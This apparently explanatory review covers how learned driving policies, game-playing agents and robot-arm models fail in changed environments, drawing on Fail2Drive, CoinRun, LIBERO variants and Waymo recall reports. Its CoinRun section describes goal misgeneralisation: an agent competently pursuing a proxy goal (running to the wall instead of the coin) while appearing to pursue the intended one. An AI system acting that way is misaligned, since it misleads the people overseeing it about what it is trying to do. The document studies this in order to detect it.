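Four of the learned models, HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, had a harmonic mean above 70 on the familiar routes. On the changed routes, their average results varied sharply depending on what the route required.

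| What the changed route requires | Example | Average fall in HM | Average HM after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A behaviour missing from training | Waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% | 39 |
| Steering round something unfamiliar | A parked car at an odd angle | 33.6% | 41 |
| Braking for something unfamiliar | An animal crossing the road | 7.2% | 76 |
| No reaction | A construction site beside the road | 4.4% | 86 |

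Performance falls most when a scene requires a new behaviour, partly because the models have no examples to copy. In CARLA's standard scenes, a car can always get past an obstacle, so the recordings never show a car waiting for one to clear. Animals are easier because the recordings contain many examples of braking for pedestrians, and the model only has to do the same for something that looks different.

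The drop in performance also depends on how well the models did on the familiar routes. Three of the four situations that call for new behaviour are paired with a familiar route on an empty road, which a decent model nearly always completes. Steering round obstacles was already hard on the familiar routes, with a harmonic mean of about 62, compared with about 86 for the familiar routes paired with new-behaviour situations. On the unfamiliar routes, the models did about equally badly in both categories.

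### What the failures reveal

Fail2Drive removes parts of construction sites one at a time, which helps show what each model relies on. When the main warning sign was missing, TransFuser++'s harmonic mean fell from 33.15 to 0. PlanT 2.0's fell from 100 to 0 when the sign was still there but the cones were gone. TransFuser++ had learned to get round the sites using the sign, and PlanT 2.0 using the cones, much like the invented policies that steer towards grey and away from green.

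PlanT 2.0's result is easier to interpret than TransFuser++'s. PlanT 2.0 handled the intact sites perfectly and had the position of every object, so poor perception cannot explain its failure. TransFuser++ often failed at intact sites as well. Gerstenecker and colleagues think TransFuser++ depended on the sign's shape in the laser scan, because the result for SimLingo, which has only a camera, fell less, from 75.74 to 56.12. However, TransFuser++ and SimLingo also differ in many other ways.

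The same team had found PlanT 2.0's dependence on cones before Fail2Drive existed. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) edited the list of objects in single scenes and checked the path the model planned. When they left only the warning sign in the lane, the model planned a path straight into it. When they moved the whole construction site to the opposite lane, the model still planned to swerve. Complete drives in Fail2Drive later confirmed the problem, with the car swerving for a construction site that was not in its way and even for a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone might stand. Anyone who knew about the dependence on cones could have predicted these failures, but discovering it took developers with access to the model's inputs.

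Unseen obstacles produced some of the lowest scores. HiP-AD, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo each had a harmonic mean between 11 and 12, and TransFuser++ had 22.78. The objects were large and clearly visible, and many came from the same source as CARLA's own, so a change in graphics probably doesn't explain the low scores. In one case, the obstacle stood out in TransFuser++'s laser scan, but the model did not mark any object there. The models seem to have learned to avoid the particular objects that CARLA puts in the road, without learning to steer around solid objects in general.

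In the test with a fully blocked road, trucks, vans or hay bales fill both lanes for 60 seconds. The harmonic mean fell by 69.5% for PlanT 2.0 and by 26.7% for TransFuser++. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed. The failure was in planning, and a passenger who saw the vehicle marked on a display would have had no reason to expect a crash.

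The wall is a more extreme case, in which every model's score fell from about 100 to 0. Four of the wall's five versions carry a life-size picture of a road. The picture clearly misled SimLingo, which planned a path along the printed road and identified a vehicle in the photograph. But the picture can't explain all the failures, because a harmonic mean of 0 requires failure on every version, including the one without a picture of a road, and PlanT 2.0 does not receive images. A more general habit of following the lane unless something familiar prevents it would explain all of these results.

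Pedestrians walking ahead in the car's lane caused a different kind of failure. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.50 to 19.68, and it hit someone in 87% of cases. It often slowed down, then came too close and collided when the pedestrians paused. Its text output frequently named a car or cyclist that was not there. Slow-moving obstacles ahead in its training data were presumably vehicles, and both its text and its driving fitted that pattern. The incorrect text therefore gave a hint of the mistake the car was making.

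Some shortcuts involve right of way. In CARLA's standard scenes, only emergency vehicles cross a junction when the test car has priority. When an ordinary car crossed instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions.

### Changes that did little harm

The models handled many changes of appearance well. Stickers, snow and other coverings on stop signs made no difference to three of the four stronger models. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises, so its rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%.

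The models also tended to respond correctly to animals shaped somewhat like people. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ detected deer and zebras more reliably than pigs and crocodiles, and HiP-AD sometimes drew a pedestrian bounding box around an animal's legs. Both models tended to misjudge the angle of oddly parked cars, reporting the angle at which CARLA normally parks them. They sometimes got past these cars anyway, but performance in these scenes dropped noticeably.

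The models mostly drove as usual past crowds on the pavement, posters of a child or a red light, and objects off to the side. None of these called for a reaction, but SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 still drove about 10% slower in these scenes, so braking can make a car look more perceptive than it is.

### Changing an obstacle by degrees

Fail2Drive compares two conditions, so it cannot show where between them a model's behaviour changes. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) instead changes one measurement in small steps. In one series, two cars are parked on opposite sides of the road, and the gap between them shrinks over 12 steps from 3.64 metres to zero. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and the four narrowest gaps count as blocked.

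TransFuser++ and a newer relative, TFv6, stopped in all 12 runs at the blocked gaps, and HiP-AD stopped in 11. SimLingo and BridgeDrive never stopped. BridgeDrive, a recent model with some of the best Fail2Drive results, pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres. TransFuser++ stopped every time for a road closed by parked cars but did not stop reliably for the blockages in Fail2Drive, so whether a model stops for a blocked road depends on what is blocking it.

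A single good performance by SimLingo can be misleading. It drove through gaps as narrow as 2.44 metres between a vending machine and some street barriers without contact, but needed about 3.38 metres between the two parked cars. Someone who had watched it pass the barriers would have expected it to manage a three-metre gap between the parked cars, but it usually scraped them at that width.

Driving models mostly cope with an unfamiliar object if they hardly need to react to it. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 different roadside objects half a metre into the lane, leaving about eight metres of road free. TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD passed all of them in every run. TFv6 stopped for the vending machine and for a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but passed the other 12 objects every time. When there was much less room, but still enough to pass, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo hit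 the vending machine in all 36 runs.

The rule-based expert that comes with Fail2Drive also failed, because its scripted way of shifting its route around obstacles did not fit this one. TFv6 and BridgeDrive had learned from the expert's demonstrations, so they would have failed even if they had copied it perfectly.

Driving models can also fail in familiar traffic. In two series, the car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. Each model met 29 gaps that were too short to use. The expert waited in 13 of these cases, TFv6 in six, BridgeDrive in three and the other learned models in none. Whether a model stops for a parked car evidently does not predict whether it will wait for a moving one.

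These experiments also show that the driving score does not consistently reward either stopping at a blocked gap between parked cars or driving through it. SimLingo averaged 52.2 by driving through, while the models that always stopped averaged about 40. BridgeDrive also drove through but averaged only 36.1. Fail2Drive reduces this problem on its blocked roads by removing the obstacle after 60 seconds, so a car that has waited can finish the route.

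CARLA's results also vary from run to run. Bulat and colleagues repeated one run five times with the same settings and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical up to a collision and then diverged. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each model with three random seeds, which is enough to make a drop from 100 to 0 convincing, but a difference of a few points between two models could be chance.

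### Cars that start out of position

None of Fail2Drive's new situations begins with the car outside its lane or pointing the wrong way. PlanT 2.0's developers turned the car by hand in four scenes where it should wait behind an obstacle for oncoming traffic. At an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees, the model's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, even though the traffic was still coming.

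The expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so whenever the car was at an angle in the recordings, the road was clear. Gerstenecker and colleagues had already added slightly shifted and turned positions to the training data, which weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. A car left at an angle by a skid would present the same cue. However, the tests covered only single moments and did not measure how often a complete drive would end in a crash.

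Training on shifted positions is almost as old as learned driving. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau developed ALVINN, a small network that steered a van. He later trained it on camera images altered to show the road as if the van were out of position, paired with the steering that would bring it back. Waymo trained ChauffeurNet (2018) on recorded trajectories altered to veer off course and return, with added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

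Current versions let the car drive after the disturbance. In *LaWanle* (2026), the simulator moves the car sideways or turns it near a junction, and a program with access to the map labels the way back, as in DAgger. The first disturbances inside junctions were at most 2 degrees and 0.875 metres, and later ones reached 15 degrees or 2 metres. In one round of fine-tuning, a quarter of each batch came from the first 1.5 seconds after a disturbance.

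Recorded human driving is poor training data for these positions. *Lao Siji* (2026) points out that when the car is somewhere the human never went, the recording describes a different position, time and phase of the traffic. The paper's training method therefore uses the recording only to determine where in the lane the car should be.

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) uses the example of a policy that corrects sideways drift only near the centre of the road. Changing the policy helps only at positions farther out where it fails but another could still succeed. Beyond those positions, no policy could keep the car safe.

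*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) proposes testing recovery directly by starting the car at many different offsets and angles and recording how often it returns to its lane. The car would have five seconds to get within half a metre of the lane's centre and five degrees of its direction, without a collision, and would have to stay there for a second. The proposal came after the author saw a policy trained by imitation leave the lane or road and steer back, although its training drives had started at most 0.25 metres and 3 degrees out of position. This informal observation did not include a count of successes and failures, but it suggests that such a policy can sometimes recover from much larger deviations than its recordings contain.

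Another approach starts from real camera images. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced the method behind NAVSIM v2, a widely used test built on recorded drives. The test has two stages, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The model first plans a path from a real image, and the test scores the path and records where it ends. The model then plans again from several synthetic views around that endpoint, as if the car had ended up slightly elsewhere.

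*Pseudo-Simulation* reports that the results correlate strongly with closed-loop simulation and reflect recovery from errors better than open-loop tests do. But the model plans only once in each view and, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes, never revises that plan. NAVSIM v2 can therefore show whether a model begins a recovery sensibly, but not whether it would keep correcting itself until the car was back in its lane.

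A policy can learn to recover. In *Race to Recovery* (2026), a prerecorded series of commands put a real vehicle into a skid, and then either a learned policy or a standard path-following controller took over. From an easy starting state, the learned policy recovered in every run and the standard controller in 70%. From a hard one, with the vehicle pointing 36 degrees off course, the learned policy recovered in 50% of runs and the standard controller in none. The learned policy had trained on racing and recovery, so these results do not show that a policy that has only copied careful driving would also recover.

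### Whether larger models, reinforcement learning or added rules help

SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, had the largest relative drop in performance of any sensor-based system on Fail2Drive. This result gives little support to the idea that pretraining on text and images helps by covering objects, such as hay bales and crocodiles, that driving data may lack. However, SimLingo's language model has only about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

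Generating text while driving has mixed effects. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo repeatedly on familiar CARLA routes, with and without text generation. Generating text improved success on 14.5% of the routes, reduced it on 23.6% and made no clear difference on the rest. They then trained a small network to decide when SimLingo should generate text. The network raised success on Fail2Drive's changed routes from 55.0% to 59.0%, but the relative drop in success from familiar routes stayed at about 30%.

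Newer driving models have done better overall, but they still do worse on changed routes than on familiar ones. Ling and colleagues list BridgeDrive at 95.0% success on the familiar routes and 75.0% on the changed ones. That is well above the best of the original seven models, but it is still a relative fall of 21.1%.

The largest general-purpose models can drive a little without a dedicated driving network. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) gave four of them control of a real Toyota Corolla on a course of cones in a car park. The car could keep moving while a model computed its next command. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt by any model got past the halfway point. The results show that broad knowledge alone was not enough for reliable low-speed driving in September 2026, but they do not measure a generalisation gap because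 the test had no familiar course for comparison.

The question is still open for reinforcement learning, because the seven models in Fail2Drive learned mainly by imitation. Neither approach has a clear lead on tests with familiar situations. Think2Drive, which was trained by reinforcement learning, had a success rate of 85.4% on the Bench2Drive routes in CARLA, compared with 83.8% for PlanT 2.0, which learned by imitation. On longer routes, CaRL, also trained by reinforcement learning, had a driving score of 64, compared with 74.7 for PlanT 2.0. Reinforcement learning gives a model experience of its own mistakes, but if every obstacle in training came with cones, the model could still earn its reward by reacting to the cones.

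Handwritten driving skills have produced the biggest improvement so far. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left the trained driving networks unchanged and added these skills as software that can take over the steering, the speed or both for tasks such as passing an obstacle or waiting for traffic. On the changed routes, SimLingo's success rate rose from 55% to 89% and BridgeDrive's from 75% to 94%.

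Those figures overstate the method's benefit, because the developers had used 68 of Fail2Drive's 200 routes to revise the software. A version they had frozen before doing so gives a fairer comparison. Averaged over familiar and changed routes, it raised SimLingo from 67.2% to 80.0% and a model called AutoMoT from 64.0% to 82.0%. SimLingo also gained a laser scanner, so not all of its improvement comes from the added skills. Even so, the results suggest that the original networks often lacked a behaviour that engineers could add without retraining them.

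### From CARLA to recorded scenes

Earlier tests covered some of what Fail2Drive tests. CARNOVEL (2020) put driving models on CARLA roads unlike those in their training, including hills and roundabouts. interPlan added safety-critical encounters to scenes from recorded traffic, but it tests only planning and gives the model no camera images. Fail2Drive provides sensor input and matches each unfamiliar route with a familiar one, but its graphics are still simulated, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not argue that its scores carry over to real roads.

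When PlanT 2.0's developers removed recordings of CARLA's Town 13 from its training data, its score on long routes in that town fell from 28.6 to 13.4. The expert scored 61.55. Part of the drop may come from the training data being less varied. Fail2Drive uses the same town, so even its "changed" routes can follow streets that were in a model's training data.

Some newer simulators rebuild real streets from recorded camera images. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) describes one, NeuroNCAP, which includes 20 dangerous scenes in which another vehicle approaches from the front or side or stops in the car's path. These simulators produce more realistic images than CARLA but need a lot of computation. Bulat and colleagues considered it too much for the many repeated runs their method requires.

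*Lao Siji* used reconstructed scenes to adapt openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that people install in ordinary cars. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final policy scored 0.96 in urban lane following and motorway cruising, but 0.72 in left turns. Nine of its ten at-fault front collisions in left turns were with crossing or oncoming traffic. This agrees with the left-turn results in CARLA, although the software, images and scoring differed.

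Fail2Drive's developers picked situations they expected to be difficult, and half of its routes contain one. A real car may drive for months without meeting a wall painted like a road, so the scores don't estimate how often cars fail in real traffic. The tested systems are research models. A commercial robotaxi may have far more training data, additional sensors and separate safety checks, and the simulator results don't show whether it has learned any of the same shortcuts.

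## Tests of game-playing and robot-control agents in changed environments

Agents outside driving also learn shortcuts like PlanT 2.0's dependence on traffic cones. Game-playing agents are useful for studying these shortcuts because they take little compute to train. A researcher can change one detail of the game, train a new agent and see whether the failure goes away, whereas the Fail2Drive tests used driving models that were already trained. Models that control robot arms are more similar to driving models, since many of them build on pretrained vision-language models, as the driving model SimLingo does.

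### An agent that runs past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. Under the rules in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward is for reaching the coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the far end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

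During training, "get the coin", "go to the wall" and "keep going right" all earned the same reward. To distinguish the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent also had a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. Anyone who used those estimates to explain the agent's behavior would have expected it to stop at the wall.

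An agent in a changed level can lose its skill and die or get stuck. It can also keep its skill but use it for the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. They define this formally by comparing p_agt(τ), the probability of the agent's path τ if the agent is pursuing some goal, with p_dev(τ), the probability of the same path if the agent only reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if the reward is low but p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

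Goal misgeneralisation is harder to spot than a loss of skill because the agent still looks competent. An agent that keeps getting stuck gives an observer some warning, but one heading for the wrong place moves just like one heading for the right place. The formal measure, which is the probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent, doesn't distinguish them either. When Langosco and colleagues calculated it in a small grid world, it was 0.07 for paths that imitated a loss of skill, and 0.9999 both for paths to the right square and for paths to the wrong one.

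An agent that has learned the wrong goal still often gets the coin by accident, because the coin often lies on its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It could have done better because it was better at dodging monsters and lava. Someone who watched ten levels would see the agent collect about six coins and might reasonably conclude that it was after coins but sometimes missed. Only levels where the coin lies off the agent's path would show that it wasn't after coins.

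It is also hard to guess which substitute goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

PlanT 2.0's swerve around a construction site in the opposite lane resembles these cases, since the manoeuvre was competent but unnecessary. The word "goal" fits this case less well, because a policy that copies an expert is not trained to maximise a reward.

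### Why more levels did not fix it

CoinRun is one of 16 games in Procgen, a test suite that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents with small training sets did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones in almost every game, and it took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. When the training levels always came in the same order, agents became good at the first several but learned almost nothing that helped when levels came in a random order.

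These are old results from small networks, though larger networks already generalised better in the same experiments. The agent that ran past the coin did so even though it had trained on 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Procgen agents needed to close the gap between training and test performance, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. The varied levels had taught it to handle new obstacles but not that the coin was the goal.

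Goal misgeneralisation became far less common when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze game where the target started out in one corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the target could appear across quite a large region.

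If driving models learn in a similar way, a few recordings of obstacles without cones around them might greatly reduce the models' dependence on cones, while many more recordings with cones would do little.

### Robot arms that reach for the usual place

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket", and produces movements. Developers commonly test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and many of the models now succeed more than 95% of the time. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with objects shifted too little for a person to notice.

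Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven things about these tasks, one at a time, in *LIBERO-Plus*. The table gives their results for two models that succeed in 97.1% and 94.2% of the original tasks, and results for a newer model from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | ΔWAM (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 56.4% | 13.8% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9% | 6.0% | 96.2% |
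| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 58.8% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| Background | 93.3% | 81.4% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 79.0% | – |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 68.9% | 58.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT's high scores on reworded instructions are misleading, because the model was hardly using the words. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, it did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

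Zhou and colleagues found that a robot arm also relied on the usual positions of objects. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there, the arm grasped the can. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed the arm's movement.

Several models from autumn 2026 do much better when objects move or the task changes, including those in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), Singh and Kanjilal's *RageVLA* (2026) and *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026). PatchWAM, from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), does not, although it is just as recent and succeeds in 98.4% of the original tasks. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-PRO, averaged over the four groups of tasks.

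| Model | Objects look different | Objects swap places | Instruction reworded | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 21% | 96% | 1% |
| PatchWAM | 81% | 9% | 97% | 5% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | – | 42% | – | 48% |
| RageVLA (smaller version) | 72% | 59% | 93% | 52% |
| Reasoning model | 60% | 58% | 73% | 57% |

RageVLA's developers rearranged the objects in nearly every training example but never varied their colours or textures. The model performs well with new positions but less well with new appearances. When the target object was 28 cm from its usual place along one axis, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts, compared with 10.5% for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal also gave the model false object positions while keeping the camera images unchanged, and its success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This is good evidence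 that the model uses the positions it receives rather than replaying a stored movement.

The 1% success rate for π0.5 on different tasks is probably too low. The usual test software took the instruction from a file name, so it could give a model the old instruction and then check for the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent rerun in which π0.5 received the right instruction and succeeded in 26% of cases. *Flex-π* (2026) reports a similar fault in LIBERO-Plus, whose software added camera details to instructions that should have stayed the same.

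Newer tests cover more kinds of change. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 22 disturbances to seven models. The models' success rates, normally between 79% and 97%, fell to between 40% and 63%. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most on average, but the models had different weaknesses. π0.5 almost always failed under the strongest motion blur, while TBD-VLA kept about two thirds of its normal success rate at every strength of blur. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies how the cameras and the robot are mounted. Average success fell from 93% to 91% at the mildest of five levels and to 51% at the most severe.

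*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that happen while the robot arm is moving, which lowered the success rates of 17 models by an average of 26.5 percentage points. In another experiment, five models each succeeded at least 69% of the time under either of two changes alone, but only 9% to 13% of the time under both together. The test had eight tasks, so a model that always completed one and never the others would score 12.5%. The five models' similar scores may mean that combining the changes made most of the tasks nearly impossible.

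### Searching for failures automatically

In all these tests, a person decided what to change. Engineers can also let a program look for environments in which an agent fails. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, built a tool called Indago for this and tried it on a parking task, a walking humanoid and a car on a simulated track. For parking, it works as follows:

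1. While the agent trains, the program records the settings of each episode (the target space, the car's position and heading, and which spaces are occupied) and whether the agent failed.
2. It discards the earliest episodes, when the agent acts mostly at random, and trains a small network to predict failure from the settings.
3. It starts from settings in which the agent once failed, makes slightly altered copies and keeps the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. It repeats this for five seconds.
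4. It runs the finished agent in the simulator with the resulting settings to see whether it really fails.

For example, an agent may have failed to park between two cars early in training and later learned to do it. Turning the car to face the other way at the start could make it fail again. The quick predictions save time because the slow simulator runs only the most promising cases. Indago found about 50% more failures than an earlier method that generated many random settings and picked the most suspicious. On held-out track data, only a quarter of the failures its predictor flagged were real, and it missed 88% of the actual ones. The search can still work with a poor predictor as long as the predictor steers it towards harder settings.

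Indago is designed to search only within the limits used in training. On the driving track it varies the bends but never puts an obstacle on the road, so it finds difficult versions of familiar situations. A similar search in the original CoinRun would rearrange the obstacles and leave the coin at the end of the level. The predictor also has little information for predicting a kind of failure that never happened in training.

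Old training records can also mislead the search. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran 4,547 recorded parking situations with the finished agent. The outcome changed in 91 of them, and in most of those the agent now succeeded where it had failed before. They also warn that a search starting from known failures may only find the same ones again. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by rewarding the search for finding varied situations. DreamTest instead learns to predict how a whole episode will unfold, and on the driving task it found 79% more new failures than the best earlier combination. It also predicted failures better on roads with more total curvature than those in training, but engineers still have to choose which features of the road can vary.

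Like Fail2Drive's scores, the number of failures that a search finds does not show how often the agent would fail in ordinary use.

### How far this carries over to driving

Failure to get round an obstacle is the closest match with driving. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, five models succeeded in fewer than 20% of attempts when something blocked the arm's path. After π0.5 was trained on eight other tasks, with ten demonstrations of each, its success rate with blocked paths rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. ROSE-Drive's handwritten skills produced a similar improvement in cars. The arm's extra training helped much less when the camera moved, raising success from 8.1% to 20.8%.

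Camera changes matter less for a car on an ordinary drive, because its cameras are fixed to the body. Such changes become important if a company puts the same software into a different vehicle or if a knock shifts a camera. These arm tests don't cover failures over right of way, because the robot works alone at a table.

How much worse a robot arm does when a bottle is moved is also a poor estimate of how much worse a car will do when a parked van is in an unusual place. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations of each task in almost the same layout, so an arm can easily learn a fixed movement. Recorded drives vary more, and success in Fail2Drive fell by about a fifth on average, not to zero.

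An arm can also usually stop without causing harm, whereas a car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision. A person who sees an arm reaching for an empty spot has time to press a stop button. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing after a disturbance raised success rates by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five models tested.

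## The record of automated vehicles on public roads

Researchers using a simulator can choose what to change and run the drive again, but unfamiliar situations on public roads are unplanned. Outsiders learn about them mostly from the company that runs the car, regulators and people who happened to be filming.

An incident is relevant here only if the operator or an official investigator has tied it to a situation that the system had rarely encountered or that its designers had not provided for. According to a California State Assembly document, a Pony.ai car hit barriers in the road after errors switched off its driving system. The company traced this to faulty code, an ordinary software fault, so the incident is not relevant here. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* reports that regulators cited 16 collisions between Waymo cars and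 objects such as gates and chains. These are harder to classify. The cars may have been trained on too few examples of chains, or their sensors may have had trouble detecting thin objects, but the only published explanation is faulty software.

Even when an incident qualifies, a learned network may not have caused it. Robotaxi companies combine learned networks with handwritten rules, maps and staff who respond to requests from the cars, and any of these can fail when something unusual happens. The source of the failure matters for foresight because an engineer can read a rule or a staffing plan in advance, but can't tell how a network will behave by reading its weights.

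Much of the detail comes from recall reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software or new limits on where the car may drive, rather than a repair in a workshop.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, opened driverless freeway rides to the public in late 2025. Its leaders expected unusual situations. Co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

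Both caused problems in 2026. The table uses Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Details of the November recall come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| Dates in 2026 | Reported entries into closed lanes or construction zones | Waymo's response |
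|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software, began to return on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway rides nationwide, then filed a recall |

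In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that marked off a lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both. A failure to recognise the zone would probably lie in a learned part of the system. The misplaced priority could be learned or handwritten, and Waymo does not disclose which. The June update addressed both causes and came with better advance information about planned closures, so its later failure doesn't show which cause was responsible.

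California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November because of the incidents that month. The DMV told the Associated Press that three Waymo cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). These may be the same three cars that the recall documents place on 9 November, but it is unclear from the public accounts. On 6 November, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

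Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV said they had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections after May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The list of dates supports the DMV. Anyone who had seen it in July had good reason to expect more incidents, but could not have predicted the night or the lane. By 30 November Waymo still had no fix and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways.

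Passengers had less warning. Elliot Slade was riding through a Bay Area construction zone in May when he saw signs, lights and police ahead as the car sped up. He could tell something was wrong only once it was already happening.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, about officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view. A car may have learned from many visible officers and many junctions without officers, but not learned what to do when an officer disappears from view halfway through a manoeuvre. Waymo had completed the update for this recall before filing it.

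An automated vehicle can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A passenger who saw the water marked on a display would reasonably have expected the car to stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo chose to avoid times and places with a high risk of flooding, but in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. TransFuser++ failed in a similar way in simulation, where it detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

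### Stopped school buses

In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its far side while students were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). American drivers meet school buses regularly, and must generally stop when a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Baron reports that Tekedra Mawakana, a Waymo co-chief executive, nevertheless called the incident an "edge case".

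Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had not caused this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

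This resembles a distribution shift inside the car. The streets and the feature hadn't changed, but the feature began to receive predictions unlike those it had worked with before. Companies commonly use learned networks to predict traffic, and a rule about giving way to buses could easily be handwritten, but it isn't clear from Waymo's filing whether either was true here. A person who had watched the older software wait properly for a hundred buses would have wrongly expected the new version to do the same, and nothing on the outside of the car would have shown the difference.

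There were some early signs that Waymo's cars were failing to stop for school buses. Waymo's engineers investigated a rising rate of these incidents in October and installed a fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after one media report, reasoning that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six incidents with the city's school buses since May, whereas Waymo dates the first known event of this kind to 22 September. Any incident before the August software release must have had another cause.

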